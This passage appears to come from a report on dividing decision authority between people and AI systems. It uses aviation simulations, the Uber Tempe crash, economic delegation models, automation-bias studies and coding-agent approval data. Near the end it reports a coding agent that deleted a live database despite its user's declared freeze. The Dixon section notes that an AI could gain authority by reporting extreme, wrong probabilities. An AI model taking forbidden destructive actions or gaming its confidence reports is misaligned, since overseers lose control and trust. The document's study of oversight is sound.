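Fewer mismatches did not mean less work. The pilot was busiest in the mixed arrangement, because he had to operate some of the controls himself and monitor the automation that handled the rest. He had significantly more to do than in either automated arrangement. The mostly manual flights also involved more actions on average than the automated ones, but they varied so much that the difference could be chance. The type of work changed more clearly, with monitoring taking up most of the pilot's effort in the two automated arrangements.

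When the simulated pilot reached his task limit, he delayed or interrupted monitoring first, which was almost inevitable because the researchers had given it a lower priority than most other tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence that a pilot who answers for the automation would stop watching it when he is busiest, though that is plausible. The researchers also treated the autopilot as responsible for holding heading, speed and vertical speed, because regulators certify it for those tasks. If the pilot answers for them too, every arrangement has three more mismatches.

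Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, varied authority and responsibility independently. They simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with three flight crews and one air traffic controller. They tested five ways of assigning the tasks, from everything on the ground to everything in the air, with each of five ways of assigning responsibility for the results, making 25 combinations. The total demand on each party depended more on what it was responsible for than on the tasks it was assigned.

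That is a useful warning to anyone who plans staffing by counting only the tasks that a machine takes over. But the result comes from a model in which the simulated crews and controller made no errors, and the software added a monitoring action wherever it found a mismatch. Real people may skip the monitoring, as the caseworker with 400 proposals has to. A designer can use the simulation to see how much work an assignment of responsibility implies, and compare that with the hours people actually have.

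### The responsibility gap

So far somebody has been responsible, if unfairly. Some philosophers argue that with certain machines nobody can be. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the case for machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar one for autonomous weapons. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control to bring about a different one.
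2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it does, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned.
3. The machine itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. There is no other candidate.

If all four are true, a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody is morally responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility. Sparrow added the principle that someone must be responsible for deaths caused by war, and concluded that using fully autonomous weapons is wrong.

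We ordinarily blame people who had less control than premise 1 requires. The owner of a dangerous dog doesn't choose whom it bites, but we blame her if she knew its temper and let it loose. Similarly, a deployer can be at fault for taking a foreseeable risk even if it didn't foresee the particular accident. Defenders of the gap can answer that this makes the deployer responsible for a careless decision, not for a death. They can add that a deployer who took every reasonable precaution isn't at fault. But then the harm looks much like any other accident, and we don't usually say that accidents leave a responsibility gap.

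On premise 2, a machine can be unpredictable in detail but predictable overall. The benefits agency can't say which payment the agent will get wrong tomorrow, but it can measure how often the agent errs, limit the amounts and keep the agent away from repayment demands. This reply works less well for a kind of failure that no test has produced. Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning in use. Most current agents run on a language model whose training has finished, but their deployers still can't list in advance everything the agents might do.

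Premise 3 is the hardest to dispute. Sparrow argues that it makes no sense to punish something that cannot suffer. Companies can't suffer either, but fining them costs their owners money and gives their managers a reason to behave differently. A law that made an agent liable, with a fund to pay its victims, would work as an insurance scheme. It would compensate people, which is valuable, without making anyone answer for what happened.

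Premise 4 looks weakest. Sparrow considers the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, but the body that bought the weapon, the officials who approved it and whoever decided how much testing was enough also made choices. An organisation can answer for the combined effect of those choices even if no individual's share is large. Sparrow could reply that responsibility spread this thinly no longer falls on anyone, and inquiries into large organisations do sometimes end with no one held responsible.

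Closing a responsibility gap by decree puts the person appointed in a double bind. An army could, for example, declare a commander responsible for whatever a weapon does. Sparrow objects that this would be unfair if the commander couldn't control the weapon. It would also break the rule of Flemisch and colleagues, because the commander's responsibility would exceed his ability.

### The moral crumple zone

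*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on a person who had only limited control over it, usually the one nearest to the accident. The title compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the person protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation behind it.

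One of her cases is the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and acting on that belief made things worse. It was easy to describe this as operator error, because the operators were at the controls and the panel's designers were not there.

The two ideas are compatible, though they sound like opposites. The responsibility gap is a claim about who deserves blame, and the moral crumple zone is an observation about who gets it. An organisation that can't find anyone who deserves blame may well blame the nearest person. But a crumple zone can also form when many people deserve blame and most of them are further away.

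### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and the system, and to take over when necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the causes of accidents but does not decide liability, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly, because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed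 it to wait one second before braking so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

The safety driver was looking down for much of that time. She told investigators that she had been watching the system's display, but the board concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months earlier. Its cameras could show whether drivers were paying attention, but it rarely checked the recordings.

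In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The Uber crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap. People at the company decided how the software would treat pedestrians, how long it would wait before braking and how many people would sit in the car. They could have foreseen that someone would cross a road outside a crosswalk. If a gap exists here, it is in criminal law, since prosecutors charged nobody for those decisions.

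The moral crumple zone fits better, but not completely. The safety driver was the only person convicted, although the board traced much of the danger to her employer. But she had the authority to brake at any time, and according to the board's findings she could have prevented the crash if she had been looking. It seems fair to blame her for using her phone. It is more doubtful that she could have stayed alert for a whole shift, because Uber had asked her to spend hours alone watching a car that rarely required her to intervene. Fitts's 1951 report had described people as extremely poor at that kind of work. A company that relies on it anyway shares responsibility for the result, but the criminal courts in the Tempe case had no way to divide that responsibility.

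### Explaining a decision that a machine made

Most people who answer for a machine's decisions never go to court. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the systems. The doctors had the final say and answered for their own decisions. The five finance workers had no final say over loans, which their banks' software approved or refused, but they had to explain its decisions to customers.

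Lee and her co-authors call such a worker the "explainer-of-record". One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations. The system had approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell the second that he didn't know why and was sorry. Two branch managers described customers bankrupted by medical bills or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had misjudged these customers, but it gave them few ways to record the circumstances or change the outcome.

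The workers in management jobs had a different difficulty. Software drew up their shifts or recommended a course of action, and they had to justify any departure from it. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with the recommendation had to explain why to the team, while anyone who followed it did not. This is close to Woods's double bind, since the worker is formally free to overrule the machine but takes on an extra burden by doing so.

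Lee and colleagues describe both situations as an asymmetry between accountability and authority, in which authority has shifted to the AI system. It would be more exact to say that the bank, which chose the software and can replace it, kept the authority and stopped sharing it with its staff. A loan officer who used to weigh a customer's circumstances now reports the software's result, and the customer still expects him to account for it.

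The study is small, and it can't separate the effect of the software's role from the effect of the industry, because all the workers who had to explain refusals worked in finance. Some of the systems may also have followed fixed rules, which would make them simpler than the agents discussed here. The study was not designed to measure how often employers punish workers for a machine's mistakes; the finance workers described embarrassment and an inability to help.

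That inability is fairly easy to reduce. The workers wanted to know which factors led to a refusal and what the customer could change to get a different answer. Lee and colleagues also recommend a way to add missing circumstances and correct a case. If a branch manager could attach a hospital bill to a refused application and send it to somebody with the power to reverse the refusal, she still wouldn't decide the loan, but she would have something true to tell the customer, and the bank would have a named person who did decide.

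## When the machine should decide: models for choosing

The banks whose staff had to explain refused loans had chosen to let software decide on applications, and the benefits agency makes a similar choice whenever it lets its agent make payments without approval. Economists and engineers have built models of this choice. The simplest compares the expected loss when a person or a machine decides, calculated as how often each errs multiplied by the loss from an error, plus the cost of making the decision.

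### The break-even for one decision

Suppose the benefits agent gets 4 per cent of payments wrong and a caseworker gets 2 per cent wrong. Her time costs 15 euros per decision, and the agent's running costs are too small to matter. If an error costs L euros, the average cost of a decision is 0.04L for the agent and 0.02L + 15 for the caseworker. The agent should decide alone when

0.04L < 0.02L + 15

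which is true whenever L is below 750 euros. If an error costs 500 euros, the agent costs 20 euros per decision and the caseworker 25, so the agent should decide. If an error costs 2,000 euros, the agent costs 80 and the caseworker 55, so she should. Fitts's lists would have pointed to the caseworker both times, because she is the more accurate of the two.

A single error rate treats paying someone who is owed nothing the same as failing to pay someone who is owed 640 euros. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a fuller way to compare a person and a machine at detecting faults, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the cost of each outcome, and how common faults are. When faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. If one claim in 100 contains an underpayment and the agent wrongly flags 4 per cent of the rest,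 it will produce about four false alarms for every real case.

### When approval pays

The agency could also have the agent prepare each payment and a reviewer approve or refuse it, again for 15 euros. If she catches a share r of the agent's errors, her work pays for itself when

0.04rL > 15

To justify her cost, the reviewer has to catch more than about 19 per cent of the errors at L = 2,000, and more than 75 per cent at L = 500. Below L = 375, she couldn't justify it even by catching all of them. The share she catches, r, has to be measured by testing real reviewers.

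| Who decides | Average cost per payment, L = 500 | Average cost per payment, L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 20 euros | 80 euros |
| Caseworker alone | 25 euros | 55 euros |
| Agent, with a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of errors | 29 euros | 71 euros |
| Agent, with a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors | 19 euros | 31 euros |

At L = 2,000, a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the agent's errors is better than no reviewer, but having her decide the cases herself is better still, at 55 euros instead of 71. An agency that compares approval only with full automation will miss this option. Approval is better than a caseworker working alone only if the reviewer catches more than half of the agent's errors.

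The formula also leaves out correct payments that the reviewer refuses. If she refuses 2 per cent of them, and each refusal costs 200 euros in delays and appeals, review costs almost 4 euros more per payment. She then has to catch 24 per cent of errors at L = 2,000 and 94 per cent at L = 500. An agency that counts only the errors its reviewers correct will overrate them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends recording four outcomes separately: errors that the reviewer corrects, errors that she accepts, correct results that she changes unnecessarily, and unclear cases that she passes on.

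An average error rate can also lead the agency to review the wrong payments. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the standard rule for a single case, which is to ask for a review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. Suppose nine-tenths of the payments are routine, with a 1 per cent chance of error, and the rest are complicated, with a 31 per cent chance. The average is still 4 per cent. At L = 500, with a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors, the agency loses 20 euros per payment if it reviews nothing, 23 if it reviews everything, and about 12 if it reviews only the complicated payments. The last option works only if the agency can tell which payments are complicated.

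Using a better model may work better than adding any kind of review to a weaker one. In a small test of 20 work packets, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared reviewed drafts from one of Anthropic's Haiku models with the work of a Sonnet model alone. No errors got through either way, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

### Formal and real authority

These formulas treat r as fixed, but how hard people look depends partly on whether looking makes any difference. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) sets out the standard economic model of this problem, which involves a superior and a subordinate.

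Formal authority is the official right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows far more than she does and their interests roughly agree, she does best to approve whatever he proposes. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it gives the subordinate real authority. The regional manager with 300 requests to clear before noon has formal authority over a 4,200-euro payment but little real authority.

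In the model, the organisation can carry out one of several projects or none. The superior's favourite is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to him. If he gets his favourite, she receives αB, and if she gets hers, he receives βb. The numbers α and β, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how far the two people's interests agree. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither person will choose blindly. Each can investigate, but the more effort they make, the more it reduces their own payoff. The superior learns the value of every project with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

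Suppose the superior has formal authority. If she is informed, she chooses her favourite project. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his, and if neither is, nothing happens. Before the cost of investigating, their average gains are

superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB

subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb

The subordinate's effort affects his gain only when the superior is uninformed, so he investigates less when she investigates more. For example, if b is 1 and investigating lowers his payoff by e²/2, his best choice is e = 1 − E. If the superior raises her chance of being informed from 0.5 to 0.8, his falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

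She can encourage him by giving up formal authority. She can then no longer overrule him, and his best choice becomes e = 1 − βE. With E and β both at 0.5, his chance of finding the answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the organisation will carry out his favourite project instead of hers whenever he finds it. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect a superior to delegate decisions that matter little to her, matter a lot to the subordinate, or are too new for her to know much about.

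The result doesn't apply to all supervision. Supervision reduces initiative when someone has to find out what the right action is, but when everyone already knows which action is wrong, as with embezzlement, closer monitoring makes people behave better. The benefits agency should watch for caseworkers who approve payments to their relatives, but if it second-guesses every judgement, caseworkers may stop asking about unusual family circumstances.

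In this model, a superior with too many subordinates can't look closely at any of them, so each works harder, knowing that his own work will count. Aghion and Tirole show that the best-run firm therefore takes on more subordinates than would make sense if their effort stayed the same. This doesn't apply to a manager of AI agents, because software doesn't investigate harder when nobody has time to check it. An overloaded manager of agents loses control without gaining any initiative from them.

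### Why an organisation might refuse a better AI

The model still applies to the people who work alongside an AI system. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the superior's investigation with an AI. With probability E, the AI learns the value of every project, at no extra cost, and then always picks the one the organisation prefers. The organisation first gives the final decision to either the AI or a person. The person, who knows how capable the AI is, chooses how hard to work. Whichever of them doesn't have the final decision can then report findings, which the other can verify. Pay doesn't depend on the result, so the organisation can motivate the person only by choosing which AI to use and who decides.

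If the AI decides, the person's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, so the person's effort falls as E rises. If the person decides, their effort is higher but usually still falls as E rises, because they can fall back on the AI. Athey and colleagues write that people may "fall asleep at the wheel".

Their worked example, in which b is 1 and effort costs e²/2, shows how much this can matter. With α set at 0.8 and the AI deciding, it gives these results:

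| Chance that the AI finds the answer | Chance that the person finds it | Organisation's average gain, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

An AI that finds the answer 60 per cent of the time leaves this organisation worse off than having no AI. Raising its success rate from 20 to 40 per cent also makes things worse. The organisation gains from the AI only when that rate is above 75 per cent. Giving the person the final say doesn't help, because an AI with a success rate below 80 per cent would then still be worse than none.

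The example generously assumes that the person always finds the answer when working alone. If the person had half as much to gain (b = 0.5), they would find it half the time unaided, and a better AI would then always help, whoever decided. More generally, Athey and colleagues find that the organisation always prefers a more capable AI if the person's interests differ enough from its own, or if the person's effort doesn't respond too strongly. So an organisation might refuse a more accurate AI, but only if it depends heavily on effort that the AI would discourage.

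Athey and colleagues name four kinds of AI that an organisation might choose. With *replacement* AI, the machine decides and the organisation wants it to be as good as possible. With *augmentation* AI, the person decides and better AI still helps. *Unreliable* AI makes the final decision, but the organisation deliberately keeps it below its technical limit so that people keep making an effort. *Antagonistic* AI leaves the decision to the person but recommends options the person especially dislikes, which gives them a reason to find something better.

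Some evidence suggests that checking falls as accuracy rises, though it comes from AI reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* ran 540 separate sessions in which a Claude model reviewed AI drafts. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so a full check, which took 27 minutes, was worthwhile when the stated error rate exceeded 4.5 per cent. The reviewers checked less as the stated error rate fell, and at 5 per cent, just above that threshold, 54 per cent of them checked every line. They were following the prompt's arithmetic, so checking can fall without any laziness.

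Evidence about people is scarcer. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred technology at work and found that only 14 dealt directly with who holds decision authority. Athey drew a milder lesson than making the AI deliberately worse, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. One way is to put known errors into the approval queue, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. This gives reviewers something to find and lets the agency measure r without causing any wrong payments to claimants.

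### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

An agent's reliability changes when engineers update it or when different kinds of claims arrive. An agency can track these changes with Bayesian statistics, starting with an estimate and revising it as evidence comes in. Suppose the agency starts from 4 errors in 100 payments, then checks 500 more at random and finds 5 errors. Its estimate falls to 9 in 600, or 1.5 per cent. This is below the caseworker's 2 per cent, so the agent should now decide, no matter how much an error costs. If the agent then makes 6 errors in the next 100 payments, the estimate rises only to 2.1 per cent, because the longer earlier record outweighs the latest results.

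Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, describes a policy that allows for changing conditions and tests it on investment decisions. An AI system recommends an investment, and an established, independently tested method recommends another. The policy gives the AI a weight w between 0 and 1 and blends them:

decision = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × established recommendation

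If the AI recommends putting 80 per cent of the money into shares, the established method recommends 40 per cent, and w is 0.25, the investor puts in 50 per cent.

The policy sets w from its beliefs about the state of the market, which it can't observe directly. At each step it multiplies its earlier probability for each state by the probability the AI now gives that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the earlier probabilities were 70 per cent for a calm market and 30 per cent for a crisis, and the AI now gives 40 and 60, the new ones are about 61 and 39. The policy then multiplies how uncertain these beliefs are, how sharply they have just changed and the expected loss to get a risk score called Belief-at-Risk. It chooses the w with the best expected return after penalties for financial risk, for relying on the AI when the score is high, for departing from the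 established method and for intervening. It also takes into account how the choice affects later periods.

Dixon ran 500 simulations of each of four kinds of AI. The figures show average annual growth:

| AI | Established method alone | AI alone | Blended by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good until it fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
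| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy prevented most of the damage from a failing AI, limiting the worst fall in value to 12.5 per cent instead of 34.8. But it also gave up about two-thirds of the extra growth that a perfect AI could have provided.

Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules, such as a fixed weight or a confidence threshold. The policy scored best with three of four kinds of AI and second-best with the fourth, which was persistently poor. But the score penalised many of the same things that the policy is designed to avoid, which gave the policy an advantage. On investment return relative to risk, it only tied with the confidence threshold for the best average rank.

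The results on historical market data are harder to defend. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised the AI's average weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the return relative to risk fell from 1.54 to −0.08. In a separate test with a highly reliable AI, the policy scored 0.39 and the AI alone scored 1.56. Dixon says the replay was meant to test how the policy allocates authority, not to find a profitable strategy. That is fair, but organisations adopt such a policy to get better decisions, and these results give little reason to expect them.

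The risk score has a weakness too. It multiplies its parts, so it falls to zero when the policy is completely certain, even of a crisis. The beliefs also depend on the AI's own probabilities. Dixon shows that the AI can't gain authority merely by reporting higher confidence, but it could by reporting extreme probabilities that are wrong, unless the separate record of its past accuracy exposes them.

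Blending suits investments better than benefits, because the agency must either send a repayment demand or not. The agency could instead let the agent handle more types of payment alone as the agent's record improves. It would still have to check a random sample of those payments to keep learning about the agent as its authority grows.

### Unknown error rates and shared mistakes

The expected-loss rule needs error rates, and most organisations know them only roughly. If the agency's 4 per cent comes from 4 errors in 100 test payments, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the break-even falls from 750 euros to about 190. At 1 per cent, the agent is more accurate than the caseworker and should decide every time. Lonkar shows that the upper limit on the error rate stays above zero even when a test finds no errors. After 300 payments without a mistake,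 the true rate could still be 1 per cent, which would mean four wrong payments a day for an agent that handles 400.

A reviewer catches fewer of the machine's errors when both tend to err on the same cases, though people often assume that their errors are independent. The same misleading tax record, for example, could lead both to the wrong decision. Suppose the agent errs in 4 per cent of cases and a caseworker working separately would err in 2 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.08 per cent of cases, and she would catch 98 per cent of the agent's errors. If half of her mistakes fall on cases that the agent also gets wrong, she catches only 75 per cent, which is the break-even point for review at L = 500.

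The agent's errors may also depend on one another. With 400 payments a day and independent errors, the agency can expect between about 8 and 24 wrong payments on most days. If all the errors come from one misread rule, it might have 24 days without errors and then 400 wrong payments on the 25th. The daily average is the same in both cases, but the agency may not have enough staff to repair the damage from so many errors at once.

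An agent can also build on its own earlier mistakes. It might calculate a payment from a household size it recorded wrongly last month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a term for how quickly errors spread through unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the agency should review everything when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of review, and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best, because each review also protects later actions. In one illustration, the best choice is to leave 78 per cent of actions unreviewed when the harm is a third of the cost of review, and 8 per cent when it is 80 per cent of the cost. These figures come from a conceptual model, not from data.

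When agents depend on one another, the right amount of autonomy can differ even between agents doing similar work. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supply chain in which each company orders stock from the next. More autonomy tended to help the companies furthest from the customer and harm those nearest, although the overall link between autonomy and costs was weak.

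### Harms that resist pricing or reversal

The value of L depends on whose losses the agency counts. Suppose a mistaken repayment demand costs the agency 300 euros in staff time and the claimant 1,200 euros in late rent and borrowing. If the agency counts only its own loss, L is 300, which is below the threshold of 750, so the agent should decide. Counting the claimant's loss as well raises L to 1,500, and a caseworker should decide instead. Some harms, such as losing a home or being accused of fraud, are hard to price. Any figure for them is partly a judgement about how much they matter, and the agency should make that judgement openly instead of leaving it to whoever fills in the formula.

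Many designers handle irreversible actions with a fixed rule instead of putting a number on the possible harm. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent asks a person first when its chance of success is too low or the action would exceed its spending limit. It also asks before any irreversible action, however confident it is. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and possible damage. The gate blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. With these rules, nobody has to estimate how bad a disaster would be, but somebody still has to decide which actions count as reversible. If the agency classifies too many actions as irreversible, reviewers will face so many requests that they approve them by reflex.

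In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior can let a subordinate act without approval and step in afterwards, but she will reverse the action only when the loss is larger than the cost of undoing it. For the benefits agency, the possibility of reversal can change who should decide. Suppose a wrong payment costs 2,000 euros if it stands, but the agency discovers 90 per cent of such errors within a week and repairs each for 50 euros. The expected cost of an error is then 245 euros, well below the break-even, so the agent can pay without approval. If the agency discovers only half of them, the expected cost is 1,025 euros and a caseworker should decide. Whether payments are reversible in practice therefore depends on how often the agency notices errors. The agency also needs a limit on total payments, since many errors, each small enough to avoid review, can add up to a large loss.

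## When a human approval is real control

The break-even formulas treat the share of errors that a reviewer catches as a number for the agency to measure. That number depends on what she knows, how much else she has to do and how her employer reacts when she says no. People who defend human approval tend to assume that all of this is in order. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The reviewer understands what the agent is about to do and what will probably follow.
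2. She has time to check it.
3. She can tell a good action from a bad one.
4. She is free to refuse, and her refusal stops the action.
5. So the agent does only what a competent person has decided it should do.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each held for 80 per cent of payments, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41 per cent.

### Understanding the action

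A reviewer sees a description of an action rather than the action itself. "Pay this claimant 640 euros" is easy to judge, but "Update household size in 1,140 records" is harder because it affects later payments that aren't in the request.

Coding agents have the same problem. A user may know what program she wants without understanding the command the agent asks to run. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct it through complex technical work. Even if they can, it is harder for them to judge a command before it runs than to judge a finished program.

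Having the system explain itself may not solve this problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations didn't improve their results further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A fluent justification for the 640 euros could therefore be worse than a link to the tax record.

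### Time to check it

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported an extreme case for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Software at Cigna, an American health insurer, picked out claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis. The company's doctors formally decided each case, but they signed the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and described the process as a way to speed up routine payments.

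*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, suggests dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is below one, approving each action isn't a real option, and the organisation must either let the machine act within preset limits or not automate the task. The caseworker with 400 proposals a day had 54 seconds for a six-minute check, a ratio of 0.15, so Ghanem would not count her approvals as oversight.

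### Telling good actions from bad

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when someone follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task that involved watching gauges. Half had an automated aid that was usually right, and all were told that the gauges were always correct. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, though the gauges would have shown them the mistake.

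Students in a simulator have little at stake, so a study of doctors is more informative. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. After ten scans with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
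|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (5) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (11) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of the misleading cases wrong. The study has no unaided readings for comparison, so some of those scans may have been hard anyway. A product that gave wrong suggestions on 30 per cent of scans would also be unusually bad. Ghanem cites an earlier review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts become complacent too and that training does little to prevent it.

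Reviewers miss errors partly because they trust the machine, but also because people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among cluttered objects, much as baggage screeners do. With no machine advising them, they missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. If payment review works in a similar way, a more reliable agent's remaining errors are harder to catch, even for a reviewer who distrusts it.

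### Freedom to refuse

From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. One explanation may be that the software was nearly always right. Researchers have also pointed to clerks' lack of time and their worry about how supervisors would react.

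An employer can discourage refusal without forbidding it. Lee and colleagues' recruiting director, for example, had to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it. An agency could instead ask for a one-line reason for every approval or refusal, and stop counting refusals against a caseworker's output. It should also tell her what she may refuse. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (Chirgwin, 2026) points out that an operator can know exactly what is going on and still be unsure whether she is allowed to step in.

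Her refusal also has to stop the action. Ghanem describes a public trial of a coding platform in 2025 in which an agent deleted a live database although its user had declared a freeze on all changes. The user had refused in advance, but the agent still had access. A stored copy of the database made recovery possible. The vendor then separated test data from live data, improved its means of undoing changes, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These safeguards all work even if the agent ignores an instruction.

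### Do people and AI do better together?

If the premises often fail, adding a person to an AI system should sometimes make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In most of them, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision, which is close to how approval works.

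The measure was Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.8 as a large one. A positive number here means the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, person or AI | −0.23 |
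| The same, in tasks that involved a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people were more accurate than the AI, they seemed able to tell which of its suggestions to take, but when they were less accurate, they overruled it in the wrong places. The combination did come out ahead on average in creation tasks, but these supplied only about a tenth of the results, and the advantage could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no reliable difference.

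So a caseworker who is worse than the agent at calculating entitlements will probably do harm by correcting its calculations, and would be more useful checking for family circumstances that the agent misses. But these experiments measured average performance, while agencies often require approval to prevent a few disasters. A reviewer could make payments slightly less accurate on average and still be worth having if she stops the agent from demanding 18,000 euros from a widow. The experiments also predate most current agents, and few involved a machine that was about to act.

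### What users of coding agents do

Most published figures on approvals in everyday use come from Anthropic and concern its own product, Claude Code. The company has a commercial interest in showing that users trust the agent and still monitor it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's first study, from February 2026. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

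New users (fewer than 50 sessions) used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users (about 750 sessions) in more than 40 per cent, according to findings reposted in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users, according to secondhand summaries by Blockchain News and JC AI Wiki.

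Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop reviewing each step as they gain experience, and instead intervene when they need to. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that they supervise well. A user who is asked to approve every step can refuse at the prompt and has little reason to interrupt, so some interruptions probably replace refusals. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it. Neither figure shows whether they interrupted at the right moments.

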